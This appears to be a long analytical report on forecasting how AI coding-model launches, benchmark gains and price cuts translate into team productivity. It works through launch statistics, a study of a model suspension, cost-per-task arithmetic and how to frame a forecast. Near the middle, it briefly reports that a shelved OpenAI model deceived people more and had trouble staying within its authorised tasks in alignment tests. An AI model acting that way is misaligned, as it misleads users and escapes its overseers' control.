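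- Image and speech models don't count. Nor do chat-only and research-only versions, slower "pro" versions of existing models, or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

Companies don't always claim that a new model is better at coding than every earlier one. OpenAI (2026), for example, presented GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as good as Astra on complex work at a lower price. The table therefore also gives a stricter count of only each company's new top models, excluding smaller models and later coding editions of the same version.

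| Company and count | Launches in 23 months | Median gap | Chance of at least one in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all | 18 | 33 days | 90% |
| Anthropic, top model only | 11 | 70 days | 76% |
| OpenAI, all | 20 | 28 days | 93% |
| OpenAI, top model only | 10 | 56 days | 73% |
| Google, all | At least 9 | – | At least 69% |
| Google, top model only | At least 5 | – | At least 48% |

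Anthropic's release dates come from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI's come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software versions are released and retired. The site's list of OpenAI models omits previews, so OpenAI's count may be slightly low. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same launches for January to August 2026, but gives later dates for some because a model can take weeks to reach outside programmers. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February and reached them on 24 February.

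Google's figures are minimums drawn from several records. Apidog's *Release notes* (2025), a copy of Google's log, dates Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to April 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) date Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, and Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) date 3.6 Flash to 21 July. The other models are Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4.

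METR's log of time-horizon results is a partial check on the count. Between March 2025 and May 2026, it records results for five generally available Claude models and seven OpenAI models that aren't open-weight, and the count includes all 12. But METR warns that it skips some models and may take a while to measure others. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, METR added it on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex the next day. Developers may already have switched to a newer model by the time an independent measurement appears.

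### The chance of a launch in any quarter

The last column of the table uses the Poisson formula, which turns an average rate into a probability:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

- P is the chance of at least one launch.
- r is the average number of launches per month.
- t is the length of the period in months.

If a company launches a model every two months on average, r is 0.5 launches per month. Over three months, rt is 1.5, so P, the chance of at least one launch, is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. Anthropic releases its top models at almost exactly this rate. Across all three companies, the chance of at least one new top model in a quarter is about 97%.

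The formula assumes that launches come at random, so that knowing the date of one doesn't help predict the next. Actual launches are more regular. If Anthropic's top models came at random with the same average gap of 62 days, nearly a quarter of the gaps would last longer than three months. The longest of the ten actual gaps was 87 days, so every three-month period between February 2025 and November 2026 included at least one such launch. The 76% in the table is therefore probably too low.

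If the gap after Fable 5.2 is typical, Anthropic's next top model would come out in mid-January 2027, early in the quarter the team of ten is planning. A forecast for that quarter should assume a new model will arrive.

### How far a launch should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of news should change a belief. It is the chance of seeing the news if a claim is true, divided by the chance if the claim is false. Suppose the manager thinks the team has a 30% chance of getting a real workflow gain in a given quarter, such as 10% more useful changes reaching customers. Then a company launches a model. The manager thinks a launch is 95% likely in a quarter with a real gain and, from the Poisson formula, 78% likely in a quarter without one.

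1. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.78, or 1.22.
3. The new odds are 0.43 × 1.22, or 0.52.
4. Odds of 0.52 mean a probability of 0.52/1.52, or 34%.

The launch therefore adds only four percentage points. Even if a real gain never happened without a launch, raising the 95% to 100%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.78, and the belief would rise to about 35.5%.

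The next table repeats the calculation with the counted rates and with other kinds of news. The chances in its last two rows are invented, except for the 12%, which is the chance that a once-in-two-years event happens in a given quarter.

| News during the quarter | Chance if there is a real gain | Chance if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launch, at one every two months | 95% | 78% | 1.22 | 34% |
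| No launch, at the same rate | 5% | 22% | 0.22 | 9% |
| A new top model from Anthropic | 95% | 76% | 1.25 | 35% |
| Any new model from Anthropic | 95% | 90% | 1.05 | 31% |
| A new kind of tool, at one every two years | 40% | 12% | 3.4 | 59% |
| A trial in similar teams finds 10% more completed issues | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |

A quarter with no launch would be much stronger evidence than a quarter with one, because it would be a surprise. The trial changes the manager's belief most because it would rarely show a gain that wasn't there, even though the manager thinks it could easily miss a real one.

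### When Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

The update above assumes that a new model might bring a gain. Events in June 2026 made it possible to test this. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but on 12 June a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from every customer. Access returned on 1 July. Developers did not choose when they lost or regained access, so the change of model had nothing to do with how busy they were or how hard their tasks were.

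*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days. While Fable 5 was suspended, most of them used Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, 10.8 points below Fable 5. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The data are public GitHub pull requests whose descriptions name the Claude model that helped write them.

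The main outcome is the share of pull requests merged within seven days. If Fable 5 were much more useful, this share should have fallen among its users during the suspension, relative to the comparison group, and then recovered. Hua estimates that the share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Even when Fable 5 was available, developers used it in only some of their pull requests, 82% in the first three days and 27% after it came back. When this partial use is taken into account, the estimated effect on a pull request that used Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

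Hua also looked at ordinary upgrades in 2026, comparing the same developers' pull requests in the weeks before and after each launch. The table shows the six upgrades for which Anthropic had published SWE-Bench Pro scores for both the old and new models.

| Upgrade | Rise in SWE-Bench Pro score | Change in share merged within 7 days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 points | −9.7 to +1.6 |
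| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 points | −0.1 points | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 5.1 points | +1.8 points | −0.6 to +4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 points | −0.8 points | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 points | −1.7 points | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 points | −3.5 points | −7.8 to +0.9 |

The combined estimate leaves out the upgrade to Sonnet 5 because it had too few suitable developers. For the other five upgrades, which cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, the estimate is −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check didn't clearly change either.

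The slight fall probably doesn't mean newer models are worse. Developers who didn't switch also merged a slightly smaller share after the launches, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after Opus 4.7 came out. But the table gives no evidence that a bigger rise in the score brings a bigger rise in merging.

Hua's data also show the risk of comparing one model's users with another's. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. Ranking the models by these figures would put the weaker one, Opus 4.8, first. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

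### How large a gain the study could have missed

In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and most had no unmerged work. Even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only 5.5 percentage points.

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua also found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the author thought the work was finished. If a new model mainly saves reviewers' time or prevents faults they would catch, this study could hardly detect it, so a team with proper review might see a benefit that these developers didn't.

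The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling, so it is the better test. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A rough calculation from this interval suggests the study would detect a true gain of 11% about four times in five. It would detect a gain of 7%, as in the planning team's example of moving from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, less than half the time.

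The true limit may be a little higher than 10%, because Hua analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of merged pull requests. Adding one understates percentage gains for people who merge only a few. For example, going from an average of 2 a week to 2.2 is a 10% rise, but adding one to both numbers reduces it to 6.7%.

Some gains wouldn't appear in these counts. If a better model cuts an hour's work to 40 minutes and the developer spends the other 20 on design or goes home early, the number of merged changes stays the same. Making each change more valuable wouldn't raise the count either. One week is also a short time for developers to find new uses for a model.

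Another weakness of the suspension as a test of losing a better model is that developers could turn to other companies' agents. Only about 7% of their pull requests during the suspension credited Claude. They opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before the launch, 5.0 against 4.8. This suggests that losing one model does little harm when people have good substitutes, but it doesn't measure how much more useful Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8.

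Hua's title therefore overstates the evidence. The study makes it unlikely that a typical upgrade in 2026 quickly raised merged pull requests by 20% or more, but its results are easily compatible with a gain of 5% or 10%, which many teams would welcome.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. This fits the descriptions, which after upgrades were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and were no more likely to be for new features. If Hua is right, a better model helps only once developers start giving agents harder tasks, and they may take more than a week to do so.

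### Launches that did seem to matter

Other records suggest that at least one launch made a large difference. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025, and tracked how much it raised their weekly commits over the rest of the year. Because these developers started at nearly the same time, the researchers could match changes in the effect to model launch dates.

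The effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. After Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the effect rose sharply. Developers getting better at using the tool is an unlikely explanation, because learning would normally produce a gradual rise. The researchers also checked early users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022. The underlying model didn't change during that period, and the users' gains didn't grow after the initial burst, which makes learning even less likely as an explanation.

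This is decent evidence that the late-2025 models mattered, though it rests on few data points. Two of the three launches in the chart brought no visible jump. The chart ends in December, so it covers only about five weeks with Opus 4.5, and Claude Code itself kept changing. The outcome measured is commits, which rise much more than software releases do. Demirer and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi (2026), who found that people using the code editor Cursor sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, especially for complex tasks. That shows more use of agents, but not necessarily more finished work.

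Merged code per engineer at Anthropic more than doubled from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Staff gained stronger models around the same time, but they could also have changed how they worked and which projects they took on.

These findings are compatible with Hua's, because that study starts with the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, just after the launch of Opus 4.5, which seems to have mattered most. Perhaps Opus 4.5 was the first model that these developers trusted with whole tasks, and later models mostly did the same tasks a little better. Neither study can confirm this explanation, but it would account for why one launch changed people's output and the next several didn't. If it is right, a forecaster who treats late 2025 as typical would expect too much from each new version.

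### A new kind of tool or a better model

Merged pull requests allow a rough comparison between adding command-line agents and switching to a newer model in the same tool. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests than projected after adding the agents, with a lower bound of 14.5%. Hua's interval for switching models has an upper bound of 10.2%, so the two intervals don't overlap. But the groups differ, and Microsoft's engineers had nearly four months to adapt, while Hua's group had one week.

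The GitHub data show a similar difference. The table gives Demirer and colleagues' estimates of the increase in commits from agents that work beside the developer.

| Agent | Weeks 1–10 after adoption | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
| OpenAI Codex | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| GitHub's agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |

By weeks 11 to 20 after adoption, when initial experimentation had passed, Claude Code users were making 2.4 times as many commits as they would have without it. Ten weeks later, they were making 3.0 times as many, a 25% increase. Better models probably explain much of that increase, but even if they explain all of it, starting to use an agent made a far bigger difference. For users of GitHub's agent, the effect kept shrinking. These estimates mix people who adopted at different times, so the 25% is only a rough guide.

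The tool's features also affected how many people adopted it. The number of new Codex users per week jumped in June 2025, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access, and then stayed roughly stable through the launches of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The main evidence on the other side is METR's randomised pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 in the same kind of tool. The models are three upgrades apart, which implies a speedup of about 22% per upgrade, still twice the upper end of Hua's interval. The difference could come from the tasks, since the pilot used a hard, easily checked problem with plenty of room for improvement, whereas Hua's developers mostly did work they could already get merged.

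A new kind of tool usually seems to matter more than a better model, but the two aren't fully separate. An agent that works alone for hours isn't much use until its model is reliable enough, and companies often launch new features alongside a model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it also gave Claude Code a preview of workflows, which run agents through plans with many steps. When a model launches, the team's manager should look mainly for new features like this. If one would let the agent take over a job that people now do, such as checking a change against every customer's tax rules, it could shift the forecast more than a ten-point benchmark gain would.

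Switching models also creates work that benchmark scores don't measure. Anthropic lists five ways software written for Sonnet 5 can stop working with Sonnet 5.5. Teams can't always avoid switching, because Anthropic retires older models. It launched Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it a year later, on 5 August 2026.

### What companies choose to launch and show

Companies choose which models to launch and which results to publish, so announcements nearly always report progress. In all six of Hua's upgrades with published scores, the new model scored higher than the old one. You can be almost certain that a company will report a better coding score for a newly launched model, so learning that the score rose adds hardly any information. The typical gain has been about ten points, so a gain of five would be slightly disappointing.

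A new model can look much better than an existing one on one benchmark and only slightly better on another. Hua points out that in Anthropic's published results, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench gap is small partly because a fifth of Fable 5's runs fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Launch announcements also rarely include confidence intervals. Hua calculates one of about 6.4 to 15.2 points for the SWE-Bench Pro lead.

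Selective reporting can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a company tests two equally good models on 20 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If the company reports only the five results that most favour the new model, that model will appear about 2.4 points better on average.

Independent tests should correct for this, but they aren't always possible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, so testers couldn't readily tell which model they were measuring.

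Companies also hold models back. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The endoflife.date list includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. The next Astra release was GPT-6.2, on 17 November.

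OpenAI had a new model that it decided not to sell during a 75-day gap between top-model launches, so the gap was not evidence that its research had slowed. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by early April 2026, two months before ordinary customers got Fable 5. Launch dates therefore depend on safety tests, government orders and business plans as well as on what the models can do. For the team's forecast, the useful date is when its developers can use a model for their work, though even that can change within three days, as Fable 5's users found in June.

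## Price cuts: token prices, cost per task and total spending

New models are now often cheaper per token than their predecessors. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, were each 20% cheaper. A team's costs may fall by much more or less than 20%, or rise, because they also depend on how many tokens a job takes, how often the agent fails and how much time people spend on the work.

### Four kinds of price cut

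People use "price cut" for four different changes:

- A lower token price for the same model. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, as Willison (2025) noted that day. A post on OpenAI's developer forum by edwinarbus (2025), *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, describes it as the "same exact model—just cheaper". Existing users paid 80% less without changing anything.
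- A cheaper new model of equal ability. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Users save only if they switch and if the two models are also about equal on their own work.
- A cheaper but weaker model. Meta's Muse Ember costs far less than the company's best model, Muse Wonder, but scores lower.
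- A lower cost per completed task. This can happen even when the token price rises. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, 2.5 times what it was then charging for GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued that Astra needs fewer tokens and fewer retries.

Whether Muse Ember amounts to a price cut, and how large a one, depends on what the buyer used before. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, lists Ember on its *Meta* page at $0.07 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. Meta's other models cost up to 10.7 times as much. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* that Ember scored 36 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, and cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder. Since the token prices differ only about tenfold, Ember must also use far fewer tokens per task.

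Wonder scores 44, so someone who switches from Wonder to Ember gives up a lot of ability. But the Japanese version of the page, *Meta:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, lists a score of 37 for Muse Spark 1.3, which costs $0.78 per million tokens. Someone who switches from Spark to Ember gets a model of similar ability at a tenth of the token price.

### How often list prices change

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely change the price of a model that is already on sale. Between January 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI did so three times, always downwards. It first cut the price of o3, then cut GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July 2026. Three weeks later it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The Sol cut was a promotion that OpenAI guaranteed only until 21 November. Anthropic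 states in its rate card that a promotional price isn't a list price, and by that rule only two of the three occasions count as list price changes.

Anthropic charged the same price for every Claude model priced in both its October 2025 list and its list a year later, *Pricing*. Opus 4.1 stayed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens after Opus 4.5 came out at a third of those prices.

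Prices change more often when a new version replaces an old one. The table compares each version's list price with the previous version's. It leaves out the smallest models, and its OpenAI entries start in February 2026.

| Line of models | New versions | Cuts | Rises | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 4 to 5.5 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet, 3.7 to 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Fable, 5 to 5.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
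| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Anthropic's table omits some model names, so those come from LM Market Cap, a price-comparison site. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) gives the price of Sonnet 5. OpenAI made both price rises. GPT-5.4 cost more than GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5 then cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to Devtake's *OpenAI shipped GPT-5.5 seven weeks after 5.4*. The only cut in that line came in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol (Yotta Labs, 2026).

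Both companies also raised the price of their best model by adding a more expensive line above the existing one. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra cost twice GPT-5.6 Sol's list price for input. Even after Fable's recent price cut, a customer who always used Anthropic's best model paid 60% more per token than a year earlier. The price per million tokens rose from $5 for input and $25 for output at the end of November 2025 to $8 and $40 a year later.

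Including those two launches, there were nine cuts and four rises in 23 months. At those rates, the Poisson formula gives a 69% chance of at least one cut in a quarter and a 41% chance of at least one rise. But at least six of the nine cuts came after 29 July 2026, and at that pace a quarter without a cut would be very unusual. So, by the likelihood-ratio method, news of another cut somewhere in the market should hardly change a forecast of finished work.

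The cost of a task can also fall when the main token prices stay the same. Much of an agent's input is earlier conversation that the model has already processed, and Anthropic charges a lower rate for this cached input. It cut that rate from $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 to $0.25 for Fable 5.1 without changing the main prices. The cost of a job with 5 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens fell from $12.50 to $8.75, including Anthropic's surcharge for storing the new input. This 30% saving appears in the table as no change.

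### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Researchers also track the lowest price for reaching a given benchmark score, whichever company sells the model. These prices fall much faster than the list prices of individual models, but estimates of how fast they fall differ widely. In the table, a tenfold fall means the price drops to a tenth of what it was.

| Analysis | What it measures | Fall per year |
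|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score, six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | Cost of running the benchmark | 5.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Cost of running the benchmark | 11.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Cost of running the benchmark | 4.7-fold |

Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, matching GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.10 in July 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops had all happened in the most recent year and might not continue.

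*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed. A model with half the token price costs twice as much to run if it writes four times as many tokens, as reasoning models often do. The paper also covered nearly ten times as many models per benchmark and left out the early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

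The difference between tokens and tasks can't fully explain why estimates of the price decline differ. On WeirdML, the cost per task of reaching a given score halved about every two months in the two years to mid-2025, or about a 64-fold fall each year. The rate of decline also depends on the score level. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A researcher who tracks several high scores will therefore report a faster fall than one who fits a single trend to all the models.

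The evidence for coding is thin. The 4.7-fold estimate for SWE-bench Verified comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price could have risen. More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) put Luna's cost per task at roughly 6% of what models of similar ability had cost a year earlier. That would be a 17-fold fall, but OpenAI sells Luna and chose the comparison.

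Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked at list prices without holding the score fixed. The price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. Part of that contrast arises because Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the group. Still, the result fits the count above, in which the best models became more expensive as older abilities became cheaper.

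### Efficiency, competition and subsidy

A company can cut prices because its models have become cheaper to run, a rival is undercutting it, or it is willing to lose money. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which should sell close to cost because any company can host them. For science questions, their estimates imply that the 5.3-fold yearly fall combines a factor of about 1.4 from cheaper hardware, 3.2 from better methods and 1.15 from thinner profit margins. For mathematics, the margin factor is 2.5. The method is rough because hosting companies' margins may also have changed.

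OpenAI attributed its July 2026 price cuts to efficiency. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote some of the low-level software that runs it, which helped reduce the cost of serving Sol by 20%. But OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged when it cut Luna's by 80%, so other savings or a lower margin must explain most of Luna's cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition, including from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and reports that customers had recently seemed much more interested in price.

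Subsidy is harder to prove from outside. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) argues that Meta sells Muse Spark near or below cost, which it can afford because it earns its money from advertising. Meta also gives a discount to customers who let it train on their data. Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* lists Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 and $4.25 for customers who keep their data private, and at $0.10 and $0.20 for those who share it. A company with confidential code may be unable to accept the discount.

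None of these causes makes a model better at the team's work, but they affect how long a low price is likely to last. Efficiency gains should persist, whereas a promotion or subsidy can end in the middle of the quarter a manager is planning for.

### Why the bill can rise while token prices fall

The amount a team spends on tokens is the product of four numbers:

Token bill = p × n × a × N

- p is the average price per token.
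- n is the number of tokens per attempt.
- a is the number of attempts per accepted result.
- N is the number of accepted results.

If the token price halves but the agent uses twice as many tokens per attempt and the team makes 1.5 times as many attempts per accepted result, the token cost of each accepted result rises by 50%.

The estimated cost per task of Meta's Muse Spark models rose in 2026 while their token prices stayed the same. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that version 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task on its index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put version 1.3 at $0.55, with Meta still charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis revised its index between the two estimates, so the models may not account for the whole increase. But *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), its August note on the version in between, also reports better results at a higher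 cost per task. On a test of professional work, version 1.3's highest effort setting used 62% more reasoning than the setting below it.

The same thing happened with Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the same token prices, but Christie found that the newer model wrote about 2.5 times as much per task.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Both can happen because a higher score can require many more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next record score requires a hundred times as many, it costs ten times as much as the previous record.

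Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden of inference costs may not last, since the price of a given capability falls quickly. A team benefits from this if last year's capability is enough for its work, but it may never see the saving if it moves to the best model at every launch.

Total spending also rises when people find more uses for an agent. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code grew far faster than the number of pull requests, even though Anthropic launched the much cheaper Opus 4.5 midway through the study period.

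### Cost per completed task

Cost per completed task includes failed attempts and the time people spend on them. In a simple case, someone checks every attempt and the agent tries again until one passes:

C = (k + h) / q

- C is the average cost of an accepted result.
- k is the token cost of one attempt.
- h is the cost of a person's time to check it.
- q is the chance that an attempt is acceptable.

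Suppose checking each attempt takes $20 of a developer's time. A strong model uses $5 of tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so an accepted result costs $25/0.8, or $31.25. A weak model uses $0.50 of tokens but succeeds half the time, so an accepted result costs $20.50/0.5, or $41. Even if the weak model were free, an accepted result would cost $40. These figures hold only if a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. On tasks that an agent always fails, retrying would only add cost.

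PitchBook also estimates that, at a fixed standard of quality, a representative business task cost about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the model that had the lowest token price in its comparison. Switching to a model with cheaper tokens can therefore raise the cost of work if that model fails more often. PitchBook's conclusion that any cut in list prices can raise the true cost of work is too broad, because a lower token price for the same model can only lower the cost of the same job.

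Sellers of expensive models have an interest in promoting cost per task over token price. CloudZero (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at Astra's launch that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. Brockman is right about the measure, since a model with a higher token price can cost less per task, as Fable 5.2 did compared with Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode. But a buyer still has to check whether Astra saves enough tokens and retries to justify its price.

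### What a cut does to the cost of two jobs

How much a lower token price saves depends on how much of the total cost is spent on tokens. The table compares two invented examples, a task that an engineer does with some help from AI and a job that agents do mostly by themselves.

| | Engineer with AI | Mostly agents |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | $200 | $100 |
| Tokens | $10 | $300 |
| Total | $210 | $400 |
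| Total if token prices halve | $205 | $250 |
| Saving if token prices halve | 2.4% | 37.5% |
| Saving from a 20% cut | 1.0% | 15% |

The percentage saved on the total cost is the token share of that cost multiplied by the percentage cut in token prices. Halving token prices therefore saves 2.4% of the first total, where tokens make up 4.8% of the cost, and 37.5% of the second, where they make up 75%.

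Most software teams are probably closer to the first case. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5 costs about 70 cents, far less than an hour of a developer's time. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by an Artificial Analysis speaker, reports that leading coding agents cost over $4 per task and cheaper ones under 50 cents. At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month. If a developer costs an employer $15,000 a month, tokens are about 5% of the combined cost, and halving their price would save less than 3%.

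In the mostly automated job, $400 would now pay for 1.6 jobs instead of one, but 1.6 jobs need $160 of people's time instead of $100. If the people who set up and check the work have no spare hours, the team saves money without finishing any more jobs.

### When a price cut should change the forecast

A price cut is evidence of a coming workflow gain if cost had been limiting how much people used AI, but only weak evidence if the limit was review, trust or reliability. The manager of the team of ten can find out which applies by asking developers, for example, whether they have hit a monthly spending limit, used a weaker model than they wanted because of cost, or stopped an agent before it finished to save money.

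Suppose the team has an agent that tests a change against every customer's tax rules, at $50 a run. Running it on all 200 changes in a month would cost $10,000, so the team uses it only before a software release. Fable's 20% cut would bring the monthly cost to $8,000, which the team might still find too expensive. An 80% cut would bring it to $2,000, and the team might then test every change and catch faults like the double tax charge before customers see them. The manager could reasonably forecast that real gain before it appears in any record.

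If finished changes are already waiting for review, cheaper tokens are more likely to lengthen the queue than to shorten it. If developers keep an agent away from billing code because they can't rely on it, halving the price probably won't change their minds.

A large price cut could also improve reliability. Cheaper tokens let a team run several attempts and keep the best, or have a second agent check the first one's work, as the agents on the Remote Labor Index did. This helps only if the extra attempts sometimes succeed and if tests or an AI reviewer can pick out the good ones without taking more of people's time.

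Many developers pay for a subscription with a usage allowance instead of paying by the token. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it left subscription prices unchanged but made those models use up less of the allowance. A manager whose team is on such a plan can check how often developers ran out last quarter. If they never did, the team gains nothing from the cut.

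## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

A dated forecast gives the probability of a specific outcome by a specific day, so anyone can check afterwards whether it happened. The manager of the team of ten needs an outcome that can be checked in the team's own records. The manager should base the probability on the trend in AI coding ability and on how much past gains in that ability have carried over into finished work.

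### Writing a question that records can settle

Two questions about the first half of 2027 look alike:

- Will a company release a better coding model by June?
- Will merged and unreverted changes per developer rise 20% by June?

The answer to the first is almost certainly yes, since the three largest companies launch a new top model in nearly every quarter and almost always report a higher coding score. The second question could go either way, and the answer matters to the team's plan. But two honest people could still disagree about whether it had come true, because it leaves too much open. A usable version names five things:

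- Quantity: merged pull requests that nobody reverts within 30 days, per developer per working week.
- Population: the developers on the team on 1 January 2027 who are still there in June.
- Comparison: the same people's average from October to December 2026.
- Threshold: at least 20% higher.
- Date: the average for April to June 2027, which the manager calculates on 31 July, when the last changes have had their 30 days.

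This question measures growth in output, not uplift, because it doesn't compare the team's output with what it would have been without AI. A quiet autumn or a new testing system could produce the same 20%. The forecast is still fine for planning, but a manager who wants to attribute the growth to AI would need a comparison group. Merges can also rise because people read the code less carefully, as partly happened at the company He and colleagues studied. A second question about completed issues would guard against this.

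Loose definitions cause trouble for professional forecasters too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had to define that phrase more precisely before estimating the prediction's probability, which he put at about 6% at the time.

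### Extrapolating from time horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to date a milestone it calls Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until the summer of 2026, the group's forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. The simplest version of the method needs three numbers:

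T = d × log₂(H/h)

- T is the time until Automated Coder arrives.
- d is the doubling time of the horizon.
- h is the best model's horizon today.
- H is the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.

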